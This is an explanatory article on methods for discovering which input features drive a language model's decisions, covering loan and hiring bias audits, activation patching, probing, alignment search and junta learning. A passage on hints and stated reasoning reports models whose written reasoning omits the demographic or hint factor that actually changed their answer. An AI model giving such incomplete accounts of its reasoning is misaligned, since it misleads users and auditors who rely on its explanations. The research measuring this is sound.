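# Automated discovery of the input features that drive a language model's behaviour

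## What it means for an input feature to matter

Automated feature discovery is the search for properties of a text that change what a language model does with it. A language model is a program trained to predict how a text continues, and organisations increasingly use such models to make or prepare decisions about people. Most methods for explaining those decisions measure the effect of a property the analyst has already named, such as an applicant's gender, whereas discovery methods also aim to find the property.

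Suppose a bank uses a language model to approve or reject written loan applications. Each application lists income and debt and includes a few paragraphs about the applicant. Nobody at the bank knows which details affect the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on a task of this kind, using 2,500 synthetic applications. In one case, adding a single sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation flipped the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, although every financial figure stayed the same. The model's written reasoning discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times, once as an insurmountable concern and once as a concern that good credit outweighed, and neither answer cited religion. Over all 2,500 applications, the model approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often.

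The model takes in an application as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts the tokens into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's output. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, which is called sampling. An analyst with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the activations and the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine the computation. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, distinguish more levels of access, since some methods need only some of the internal information, such as the gradients, which measure how fast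 the output changes as an input number changes.

### A definition of relevance

The simplest definition comes from the theory of learning, where it applies to functions of yes-or-no variables. Kolountzakis, Markakis and Mehta (2005), in *Learning symmetric k-juntas in time n^{o(k)}*, call variable $i$ relevant to a function $f$ if there are two inputs that differ only in position $i$ and on which $f$ gives different outputs:

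$$\exists\, x, x' : \quad x_j = x'_j \ \text{ for all } j \neq i, \quad f(x) \neq f(x').$$

One such pair is enough to show that a feature matters. To show that a feature is irrelevant, the analyst would have to rule out every such pair, which is feasible for a short form but not for free text.

If every application were a form with fixed boxes, it would be easy to find one box that affects the decision. We could turn an approved form into a rejected one by changing one box at a time. At some step the decision would flip, and the box changed at that step would be relevant. This method requires a list of the boxes and the ability to submit altered forms. Without that ability, the task is hard even when the list is complete. Kolountzakis and colleagues estimate that if a learner sees only randomly drawn inputs with their outputs, exhaustive search takes roughly $n^k$ steps, where $n$ is the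 number of variables and $k$ the number that matter. With a hundred variables, three of them relevant, that is about a million steps. Free text doesn't come with a list of features, because nothing in a paragraph marks where one feature ends and the next begins.

Language models bring a further complication. Because the software samples its answer, the same application may win approval on one run and fail on the next, so two single outputs do not settle whether anything in the model's response changed. The comparison has to be between probabilities. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give a graded version of the definition for numerical outputs: the largest change in $f$ over all pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature. Elsewhere in their framework they compare whole distributions, using a distance $D$ that is zero only when the two distributions are identical.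 Together these give

$$R_i = \sup_{x,\,x' \text{ differing only in } i} D\big(p(\cdot \mid x),\, p(\cdot \mid x')\big),$$

where $p(\cdot \mid x)$ is the model's distribution over answers to input $x$, and "sup" can be read as "the largest value of". Feature $i$ is relevant when $R_i > 0$. With two possible answers and the usual choice of distance (total variation), $R_i$ is just the largest shift in the probability of approval. A sentence that lowers this probability from 0.58 to 0.53 is relevant, although "approve" remains the likelier answer.

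This condition is easy to meet, because almost any rewording will probably change a language model's probabilities slightly. Analysts therefore also want to know how large an effect is and how many applications it affects. Averages answer this only in part, because opposite effects cancel out. The causal measure in *Null importance* compares outcomes over a whole population, with the feature set to one value and then to another. A sentence that helped half of the applicants and hurt the other half equally would score zero, even though it was relevant to all of them. Arcuschin and colleagues' test has the same limitation, because it counts the applications whose decision flips in each direction and flags a feature only when the two counts differ significantly.

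### Three things called a feature

The definition leaves open what $i$ stands for, and researchers use the word "feature" for at least three different things. In the survey by Madsen and colleagues, input features are tokens, and an explanation highlights the tokens most responsible for a prediction. A loan officer would more naturally think of a concept that the text expresses, such as formal tone, which can run through every sentence without belonging to any one of them. Researchers who study the inside of models use the word for various units in the activations. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists single neurons, directions in the space of activations, the learned units of sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as a few active units out of a large set) and the components of circuits. Here, *input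 feature* covers both tokens and concepts, since both are properties of the text, and *latent* means a learned unit of a sparse autoencoder.

The choice affects how strictly "differ only in $i$" can apply. Deleting a token leaves the rest of the prompt untouched, but making an application more formal means changing its words, and the new words may also make it longer or suggest a better education. Real pairs of texts can therefore only approximate the definition when the feature is a concept. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to screen their edits for such side effects, which removed 42% of the candidate concepts. They acknowledge that some confounded edits may still have passed.

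A unit inside the model poses a different problem, because it may become active on formal prose even if the model's decision does not depend on that unit.

### Correlation and intervention

Joshi and colleagues sort questions of this kind using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates association, intervention and counterfactuals. For a statement that a loan applicant owns a home, the association question is whether applications with the statement are approved more often. The intervention question is whether inserting it raises the approval rate, and the counterfactual question is whether a particular rejected applicant would have got the loan with it. Records of past decisions can answer only the first question. The analyst can test whether the statement has any effect by altering the prompt and submitting the changed applications. Claims about a model's interior are harder to establish.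 In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method behind them supported.

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a lender that looks mainly at yearly income. An explanation method based on association may give a high score to every detail that correlates with income, whether or not it affects the decision, so a rejected applicant learns little about what to change.

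Much of the disagreement is about what it means to leave a feature out. Many explanation methods compute Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by leaving features out in various combinations and averaging over the values they might have had. If the model predicts loan default, for example, those values can be drawn from applicants who resemble the current one in other respects, which preserves the correlations in the data, or from all applicants, which breaks them. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) for breaking them, because this corresponds to intervening on the model's input. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) tests both options on a simple statistical model of loan default. The experiment ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to the average in that order, to see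 how far the predicted risk fell. The intervention-based ranking lowered it significantly more. This is evidence about which features the model uses, but it does not show that the same changes would make an applicant less likely to default.

Association can also miss a feature altogether. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, constructed a case with five yes-or-no features in which the outcome is "yes" when exactly one of $X_1$ and $X_2$ holds. $X_4$ is always the opposite of $X_2$, roughly as owning a home is the opposite of renting one. $X_3$ plays no part in the outcome, and $X_5$ is always its opposite. They then applied definitions of relevance from the literature of the time:

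| What the definition asks | Features it counts as relevant |
|---|---|
| Does knowing this feature alone shift the odds of the outcome? | none |
| Does it add information once all the others are known? | $X_1$ only |
| Does knowing it shift the joint odds of the outcome and the other features? | all five |

Testing each feature on its own finds nothing because $X_1$ and $X_2$ matter only in combination, an extreme case of an interaction. Testing what information each feature adds to the others misses $X_2$ because $X_4$ carries the same information. John and colleagues therefore distinguished two kinds of relevance. $X_1$ is strongly relevant because no other feature can replace it. $X_2$ and $X_4$ are weakly relevant because a predictor needs one of them but not both.

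That is a sensible answer for someone choosing which data to collect, but it doesn't settle which of the two statements a finished model uses, and no amount of data from this population could. Settling that takes an intervention, such as changing the statement about renting, leaving the one about owning alone, and checking whether the model's output changes. The edited application then contradicts itself, and a model may behave differently on odd inputs than on ordinary ones. The edited loan applications in *Biases in the Blind Spot* also included some improbable people, such as a Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

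### Known and unknown features

To intervene, an analyst must choose something to change, and so far the analyst has always had a candidate in mind. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) classifies tasks by whether the concept is an input to the method or its output. The concept is an input when an analyst wants to detect whether a text mentions dogs or to make a model's answers less sycophantic. It is the output when a researcher wants to find out which concepts in news headlines predict how many readers engage with them. In the bank example, an analyst who asks "Does the applicant's gender affect approval?" already has a concept, gender, while one who asks "What affects approval?" still has to find one.

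They drew this distinction to defend sparse autoencoders, which had performed worse than simple baselines in two large evaluations. They argue that those evaluations covered only tasks with a known concept, and so leave open how well sparse autoencoders work for discovery. They do not claim that the distinction explains every result, and it is useful even if the defence fails.

"Unknown" here means not known to be the answer to the question, though the concept itself may be familiar. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a researcher can understand what surprise is without knowing that surprise in a headline predicts clicks. The loan results are similar. Signs of English proficiency raised approval by 3.5 and 4.8 percentage points in two of Google's Gemma models and by 2.1 points in its Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a formal tone raised it by 3.3 and 4.4 points in the Gemma models. Any loan officer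 would understand both features, but the earlier manual analyses had not covered them.

Once someone has named a feature, the analyst can label texts for it directly and test the claim that it matters without using the method that suggested it, as Peng and colleagues point out. An unreliable method can therefore still be a useful source of candidate features, provided the later test is sound.

### What the analyst has to supply

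Even a method that returns concepts starts from some prior knowledge. Three kinds are common, and discovery methods differ in which of them the analyst no longer has to supply.

The list of candidate features limits what a test can find. Fairness metrics often require a finite list of protected attributes, and Madsen and colleagues warn that such a list will probably be incomplete. For example, a bank that tests only for the effects of gender, race and age won't find out whether tone also affects its model's output.

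Whether a feature counts as relevant can also depend on the unit of analysis, meaning the kind of piece into which the method divides the text, such as tokens, sentences or concepts. John and colleagues give the example of a colour with four possible values, encoded as four yes-or-no indicators. Any one indicator can be worked out from the other three, so under most definitions each one is irrelevant, even when the colour determines the outcome. Similarly, if an application reveals the applicant's gender through a first name, pronouns and a form of address, deleting one of these may not change the outcome as long as the others remain. For a related reason, Arcuschin and colleagues kept six versions of the gender concept separate in their hiring task. Some edits swapped pronouns, while others changed "Neil" to "Neila" or added explicit markers, and each may capture a slightly different aspect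 of the bias.

Finally, whether a feature matters depends on the input used for comparison. An analyst could delete the sentence about religion, name a different religion, or substitute a neutral remark of the same length, and each change measures a different effect. Replacing an income of 40,000 with 20,000 may change the model's output, while replacing it with 41,000 may not. For numbers, the conventional comparison is the average, which the loan-default experiment used. Paragraphs have no average, so a person or a program must write the alternative text, and the size of the effect will depend on what they write.

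## Where interpretability methods need the answer in advance

Interpretability researchers have precise tools for measuring how a feature affects a language model, and some trace that effect through the activations. Most of these tools start from a comparison or label that the analyst supplies. Five common methods each require something different: a pair of prompts, a set of labelled texts, a hypothesis about the model's intermediate steps, a list of attributes, or a hint placed in the prompt.

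### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to locate the parts that carry a piece of information. A standard test case is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes such sentences. A simple procedure that gives the right answer is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

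The analyst first runs the model on the sentence and saves its activations (the clean run). The analyst then runs the model on a corrupted prompt, for instance one with the second "John" changed to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. In a third run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the software replaces the output of one component with the value saved from the clean run. The component might be an attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between positions in the text. If the output shifts back towards "Mary", that component carries information that helps to decide between the two names. The analyst repeats the third run for every other component.

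To measure the shift, the analyst can use the scores, called logits, that the model computes for each token before converting them into probabilities. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is the logit difference, $LD$. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale the result so that 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery:

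$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and 0 after the patch, the effect is 0.5.

Prior knowledge enters when the analyst writes the corrupted prompt, and again when the analyst picks "Mary" and "John" as the two answers to compare. Whatever the two prompts have in common stays constant throughout, so the experiment cannot reveal its influence. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish the two politicians, but it misses components that only register that the answer is a country. They also list several ways of changing the names in the shopping sentence,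 each of which traces a different property. For the version with Mary and John, the list looks like this:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Bob | where the model represents the names |
| Mary and John … Mary | who receives the object, and where that name stands in the sentence |
| John and Mary … Mary | who receives the object, with the position of the name held fixed |
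| Mary and John … Alice | whether a name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all the components that deal with the names |

None of these changes affects the object in the sentence, the apple. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 sentences of this type with eight different objects, including a drink, a book and the keys. They counted a failure whenever the first word of the continuation was not the expected name. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys" (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). When they regenerated the sentences with other random seeds, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93.3%. Researchers had treated the objects as interchangeable filler. Comparing two prompts that differ only in their names can't reveal this effect, because both prompts contain the same object.

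The usual measure, the logit difference between the two names, might not expose it either. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, but that figure ignores every other word the model could have written. Moghadasi and Ghaderi do not report what the model wrote when it failed, and if it wrote some third word, the logit difference could still have favoured the right name. Their result comes from one small model, but it shows that a word nobody had thought to vary can dominate the outcome. An analyst who already suspects the object can easily write a pair of prompts, one with "an apple" and the other with "the keys".

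Even with a fixed pair, the result depends on the direction of copying. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. If the answer requires two components together, restoring only one doesn't recover it, but disrupting either one breaks it. If either component can produce the answer alone, restoring one is enough, and disrupting only one leaves the answer intact. Wang and colleagues found such backup components in GPT-2 small, where some heads copy the name to the output only after the researchers disable the heads that normally do it.

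### How the choice of contrast changes the result

An analyst can avoid writing a second prompt by corrupting the first with random noise. This method adds random numbers to the model's internal representation of the important words, but the analyst must still decide which words those are. Zhang and Nanda compared it with swapping the words for similar ones. When a larger version of GPT-2 had to recall facts, such as which city a landmark is in, noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16, which nearly disappeared with swapped words. Across their settings for this task, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

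The two methods also picked out different attention heads on the Mary and John task. When the measure was the probability of the right answer, swapping found one of the three heads that copy the name to the output, while noise found none. Of the two heads that detect a repeated name, noise found one and swapping found neither. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise creates inputs unlike those the model normally processes, which disrupts the mechanism under study. They recommend swapping but do not claim that results from noise are illusory. On this evidence, swapping is more trustworthy, though it requires more knowledge of the sentence.

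Another alternative replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of reference texts. Wang and colleagues point out that this removes only the information that varies within the set. In a set of Mary and John sentences, one name always occurs twice, so the average preserves the information that a name is repeated. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, which makes sense only if one already expects repetition to matter.

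Results are sometimes more stable than these comparisons suggest. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences, or chains of amino acids, as language models learn from text. Many proteins contain a segment that occurs twice, exactly or with small changes. They hid one amino acid in one copy, and the model could recover it from the other. To find the components responsible, they corrupted the intact copy in four ways: replacing its amino acids with the most similar ones, replacing half of them with highly dissimilar ones, shuffling their order, or masking them all.

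For each type of corruption, Pomerants and colleagues searched for a circuit, a subset of the model's components that retains at least 85% of the full model's performance on the task. Replacement with similar amino acids gave the smallest circuits, and the circuits from the other corruptions largely contained these. A circuit found with one corruption also performed comparably when tested with another. Shuffling recovered 83% of the individual neurons that the first method had identified. They conclude that the choice of corruption mostly affects the size of the circuit and that all four types recover the same core mechanism.

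But the researchers designed all four corruptions to destroy the same feature. They knew beforehand that the model relied on the repeated segment, and they checked this by corrupting an unrelated segment of the protein, which did much less damage. Their comparison is good evidence that exactly how a known feature is removed need not matter much. It doesn't address the harder problem of the keys, where the deciding feature is the same in both prompts.

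### Labelled examples and concept vectors

Probing uses a collection of labelled texts in place of a pair of prompts. The analyst runs the model on the texts, labels each according to whether it has the property of interest, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. A concept vector is a direction in the space of activations that separates two such groups. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, describe the standard way to obtain one, which is to subtract the average activation of one group from that of the other. They did this for race and gender, using short synthetic scenarios labelled by group, and divided each coordinate by its typical spread $\sigma$:

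$$u \;\propto\; \frac{\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar h_{+}$ and $\bar h_{-}$ are the two averages, and $u$ has length one. They then neutralised the concept while the model processed new résumés. If $v$ is an activation and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups along $u$, the edited activation is

$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u.$$

The edit gives every applicant the same value along $u$. It brought the racial and gender differences in interview rates below 2.5 percentage points in all four open models tested, and typically below one point. It also reduced the bias when a résumé revealed race through a college affiliation, although the labelled examples had signalled race through names. A single labelled concept can therefore cover clues that the analyst never listed.

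It will not reveal a second concept, though. To get a direction for formality, the analyst would have to collect formal and informal applications, which they would do only if they already suspected that formality matters.

The labels can also describe the outcome instead of a concept. Moghadasi and Ghaderi trained a classifier on the activations of GPT-2 small to predict whether the model would fail on a sentence. The classifier scored 0.929, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, without any information about which object the sentence mentioned. Nobody had to suspect the keys in advance. But the result was a weighted combination of 768 numbers, and somebody still had to work out which property of the text those numbers reflected.

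### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search requires a hypothesis about an intermediate step in the model's computation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, applies the method to the addition of two-digit numbers. The hypothesis is that the model carries the one. The analyst writes this as a small program with a variable for the carry. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the program returns 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If we put that 0 into the first calculation, the program returns 32.

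A language model that stores a carry should behave the same way. Copying the stored value from its run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25 should change its answer to 32. The search looks for where the model stores that value. It starts with random directions in the activations at a chosen layer and word, and swaps the part of the activation along those directions between the two runs. It then adjusts the directions until the model's answers match the program's as often as possible. The final test uses new pairs of inputs. The search needs the program's answer as the target for every swap, so it cannot begin until someone has named the variable.

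The benchmark compares these learned directions with four other ways of choosing what to swap: single neurons, principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), sparse autoencoder latents, and the whole activation. The table gives the percentage of swaps after which the model's answer matched the program's, averaged over layers:

| Named variable and model | Learned directions | Neurons | Principal components | Latents | Whole activation |
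|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in science questions, Gemma-2 | 76 | 63 | 64 | 54 | 43 |
| The same, Llama-3.1 | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | 75 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Carry in addition, Gemma-2 | 31 | 33 | 33 | 32 | 30 |
| Carry in addition, Llama-3.1 | 52 | 52 | 47 | 41 | 35 |

In the first three rows, the learned directions beat the next best option by 2 to 12 points. Mueller and colleagues also used the program to select which neurons, principal components and latents to swap, so the gap reflects only the additional benefit of fitting the directions to the variable, not the full benefit of knowing it. They acknowledge that the gap is unsurprising, because distributed alignment search is the only one of these methods that learns its units with the program as a guide.

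Supervision didn't help find the carry. All methods performed at chance on Gemma-2, with only faint signs of success on Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that directions cannot capture. Researchers can use the experiment to reject a proposed program but not to find a replacement, so how the models add remains unknown.

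They also excluded every example the model answered wrongly, as did Pomerants and colleagues in the protein study. This is reasonable for explaining how a model succeeds, but a feature that mainly causes errors, as "the keys" did for GPT-2 small, would largely disappear from the data before the analysis began.

### Substitution audits

Bias audits usually don't need access to a model's activations. Researchers create versions of a résumé that differ only in a name or pronoun and compare how often the model recommends an interview, following an older method for detecting discrimination by human employers. The researchers supply the attribute and the words that signal it.

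Karvonen and Marks repeated earlier hiring audits whose prompts included an instruction not to discriminate. In the simple setting, racial differences in four open models' decisions were below two percentage points. They then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, the difference in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Three leading commercial models of the time showed differences of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. These differences disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, and returned when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

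The attribute tested was race throughout, and it mattered only in combination with other parts of the prompt. It is unclear what in the company description produced the effect. Karvonen and Marks suspected its language about diversity, so they removed all such phrases and retested the commercial models. The bias persisted at a similar size, which ruled out that explanation, but the audit provided no way to identify which feature to test next.

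Removing names from a résumé doesn't remove all information about race either. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network to anonymised résumés, either at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly white. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college also signals prestige and region, so the substitution alone doesn't prove that race was the cause. Neutralising the race direction reduced the difference, which is stronger evidence that it was.

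The study covered only race (Black or white) and gender (male or female), leaving out attributes such as age, disability and pregnancy. Other researchers have found effects of disability, political affiliation and education, but they had to choose each attribute first. Arcuschin and colleagues tried to remove that requirement with an automated search, which found that formality and English proficiency affected loan decisions.

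### Hints and stated reasoning

A model's written reasoning can omit the factor that drove its decision, so an analyst cannot rely on reading it to find that factor. Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 résumés for which changing the demographic signal had flipped the decision, and it never mentioned race or gender as a factor. They could detect this omission because they already knew which attribute had caused the change, and therefore which words to look for.

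Hint tests generalise this check. The analyst takes a question with a known set of answers and adds a hint that points to one of them. If the model switches to that answer, the analyst checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this approach. Their hints included a pattern in where the right answers appeared in earlier example questions, which influenced the models but went unmentioned in their explanations.

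Newer models trained specifically in step-by-step reasoning do better on such tests. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, placed hints in multiple-choice knowledge questions. When a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. The type of hint also matters. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the model's own reasoning, as though the model had written them. Qwen3-235B disclosed the influence of plausible hints about 71% of the time, but disclosed the influence of extreme hints only 17.9% of the time.

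These percentages are for inserted hints, and it is unclear how well they apply to features that occur naturally in a text. Chua and Evans caution that they measured only one aspect of honest reasoning. An analyst who didn't know which feature decided a loan application would have no hint to look for, and could not tell whether an explanation was complete.

### The case for naming the feature first

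Starting from a named feature is useful because it produces a test that can fail. Moghadasi and Ghaderi first noticed the effect of the keys through a sparse autoencoder latent that was active on those sentences and automatically labelled "cryptographic keys". They suspected that the model was confusing house keys with encryption keys and that this disrupted its choice of name. If so, removing the latent's contribution should have restored the right answers, but accuracy on those sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. The simplest version of the explanation was therefore wrong, though several related latents might still produce the failure together.

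A broad search also creates more chances for error. Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared 24,576 latents, so they needed a much stricter significance threshold than a single test requires. Even then, the latent most strongly associated with failure changed in four of the five sets of sentences they generated. An analyst who tests one hypothesis chosen in advance avoids most of this problem.

Many audits also specify in advance which attributes to test. Anti-discrimination laws name the characteristics they protect, and an employer who must show that a hiring tool treats men and women equally needs a result about gender, whatever else affects the tool. A discovery method that reported an effect of formal writing would not answer the employer's question. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), which compares language models with a specialised hiring model, cites one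 such legal requirement, New York City's Local Law 144 on bias audits of automated hiring tools.

An auditor with a fixed list of attributes must still choose the rest of the prompt. An auditor who swapped names in the simple prompts that Karvonen and Marks started with would have found little racial bias in Mistral Small 24B. The 11-point difference appeared only after they described the employer in the prompt, which an auditor would not have known to do from a list of protected characteristics.

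## When outputs look random because the deciding feature is unknown

Suppose the bank's model approves about half of all loan applications, and the approvals do not line up with income, debt or anything else that the bank records. The model may give approval and rejection similar probabilities for every application, so that the random draw of the next token decides each case. Or it may give one outcome a probability near 1 each time, because of a feature that nobody has recorded. "Masked randomness" is a name for variation whose source is hidden in this way, so that chance and an unrecognised feature look alike. The term is not settled, and researchers also use "randomness" for other properties of language models. For example, *The Randomness Floor* (2026) measures how far a model's token probabilities are from uniform, and finds that they are far from it even when the prompt is meaningless.

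A model's errors can look random when nobody has identified the input feature behind them. Most of the 61 Mary and John sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong mention "the keys", but to anyone who hasn't noticed this, the failures look like a general error rate of one in five.

Sampling noise can also hide a real feature, such as the sentence in the earlier example that lowers the probability of approval from 0.58 to 0.53. If the analyst runs the application once with the sentence and once without it, the two decisions differ 49.5% of the time. But two runs of the unedited application also differ 48.7% of the time, so a single flipped decision is almost no evidence that the sentence matters.

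### How much of the variation comes from the input

Repeating prompts separates the two sources of variation. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model approves an application and 0 if it rejects it, and let $X$ be the full text of the prompt. The variance of the decisions then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X])$$

The first term on the right is the average variance between runs of the same prompt, which is sampling noise. The second is the variance of the approval probability across prompts, which comes from the input.

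If the model approves half of the prompts with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.05, it approves 50% overall, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Sampling noise contributes 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The two approval probabilities each lie 0.45 from the average, so the input contributes 0.45² = 0.2025, or 81% of the total.

A model that approved every prompt with probability 0.5 would have the same overall approval rate, but the input would have no effect on its decisions. With one run per prompt, an analyst who doesn't know the deciding feature can't distinguish the two models, because both sets of decisions look like coin tosses. With two runs per prompt, the decisions agree 90.5% of the time in the first model and 50% of the time in the second. Half of the disagreement rate estimates the sampling noise (here 9.5% / 2 = 0.0475), so the analyst can calculate the split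 between input and sampling noise without knowing any features. The runs have to be independent, which they aren't if the software returns a stored answer the second time.

Applying the same formula again separates the features the analyst knows from those still to be found. If $F$ is a known feature, such as gender, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)] + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X] \mid F)\big] + \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid F]).$$

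Suppose half of the applicants are women, and the model approves 52% of the women and 48% of the men. The last term is then 0.02² = 0.0004. Sampling noise is still 0.0475, so everything else in the text accounts for the remaining 0.2021. A bank that tested only gender would explain less than 1% of the variation that comes from the input.

The split measures how much there is to find, but it doesn't identify the feature. It also depends on the set of prompts. A small input share does not rule out a relevant feature. If half of all applications contained the sentence that lowers approval from 0.58 to 0.53, and nothing else mattered, the input would account for only about 0.25% of the variance. An analyst who already suspected the sentence would need about 1,500 runs of each version to detect its effect 80% of the time with an ordinary significance test. The analyst can spread those runs over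 many applications and pool the results with, for example, McNemar's test, which compares how many decisions flip in each direction.

Most software has a temperature setting, and at temperature zero the model always outputs the likeliest token, at least approximately. This removes the sampling noise but would also hide the sentence's effect, since "approve" is the likelier answer whether its probability is 0.58 or 0.53. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, points out that different temperatures produce different distributions and so amount to different models. If the bank samples its decisions, an audit at temperature zero would therefore test a model that the bank does not use.

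### Combinations that hide a feature

An interaction between features can hide a feature even without sampling noise. John and colleagues give the example of an exclusive-or rule, under which the model approves when exactly one of two features is present. Under an "either one suffices" rule, it would also approve when both are present.

| Feature A | Feature B | Exactly one | Either one suffices |
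|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | reject | reject |
| present | absent | approve | approve |
| absent | present | approve | approve |
| present | present | reject | approve |

Suppose the model follows the exclusive-or rule, where A is a formal tone and B is a long letter, and each occurs in half of the letters independently of the other. The model then approves half of the formal letters and half of the informal ones, so tone has an average effect of zero, and so does length. Yet changing either feature alone flips the decision in any letter.

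Under the exclusive-or rule, anyone who knew both features could predict every decision, although an analyst who looked only at averages would conclude that the model was tossing a coin. If a fresh coin toss did label each example, nobody could learn to predict the next label, as Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. Repeated runs would also distinguish the two cases, because the exclusive-or rule gives each prompt the same decision every time.

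The average effect is zero only because the features are balanced. Any rule for yes-or-no features can be written as $f(x) = x_i\, g_i + h_i$, where $g_i$ and $h_i$ depend only on the other features. Chandrasekaran and Klivans (2025) use this form in *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* to explain earlier results. When the features are independent, the difference in approval rate between prompts with and without feature $i$ is the average of $g_i$. If the rule is the exclusive-or of tone and length, $g_i$ for tone is $1 - 2x_B$, which averages to zero when half of the letters are long. If 60% are long, the model approves 40% of the formal letters and 60% of the informal ones. An analyst can therefore expose some hidden interactions by changing the mix of test prompts.

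A different test, removing one item at a time, fails under the "either one suffices" rule. Suppose either a payslip or an employer's letter is enough for the model to treat the applicant as employed. If an application contains both, removing only one changes nothing. An analyst would conclude that neither document mattered, although removing both would lead to a rejection. The backup components in GPT-2 small cause the same problem inside the model.

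Averages work well in this case. If each document appears in half of the applications independently, the model approves every application with a payslip and only half of those without one. With exclusive-or, removing one feature always changes the decision, but the feature's average effect is zero. A null result from either removing a feature or averaging its effect is therefore weak evidence that the feature is irrelevant.

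### Searching through past decisions

An analyst who suspects an interaction could test features in pairs, but 1,000 candidate features form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Learning theorists study this problem using $k$-juntas, which are functions of $n$ yes-or-no variables whose output depends on only $k$ of them. The learner does not know which $k$. Chandrasekaran and Klivans credit Blum and Langley with introducing the problem in 1994.

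A bank with only a file of past applications and decisions cannot choose the inputs. The standard mathematical version of this problem assumes uniformly random inputs, so each feature is present half of the time, independently of the others. Exhaustive search for $k$ relevant features among $n$ takes roughly $n^k$ steps. Chandrasekaran and Klivans reported in June 2025 that the first substantial improvement reduced this to about $n^{0.7k}$, and that the best known algorithm takes about $n^{0.6k}$. For three relevant features among 1,000, ignoring constant factors, the three methods take about a billion, two million and 250,000 steps.

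Those are large savings, but the exponent still grows with $k$. Chandrasekaran and Klivans cite strong evidence that this growth is unavoidable for uniformly random inputs. The evidence includes a proof about algorithms that use only statistical averages over the examples, as well as results that rely on assumptions from cryptography.

The problem becomes much easier if the features are slightly out of balance, as when a 60% share of long letters exposed the effect of tone. Kalai and Teng showed that small random shifts in the frequencies of independent features will very probably give each relevant feature a measurable effect of its own. The learner can then pick out the features one at a time.

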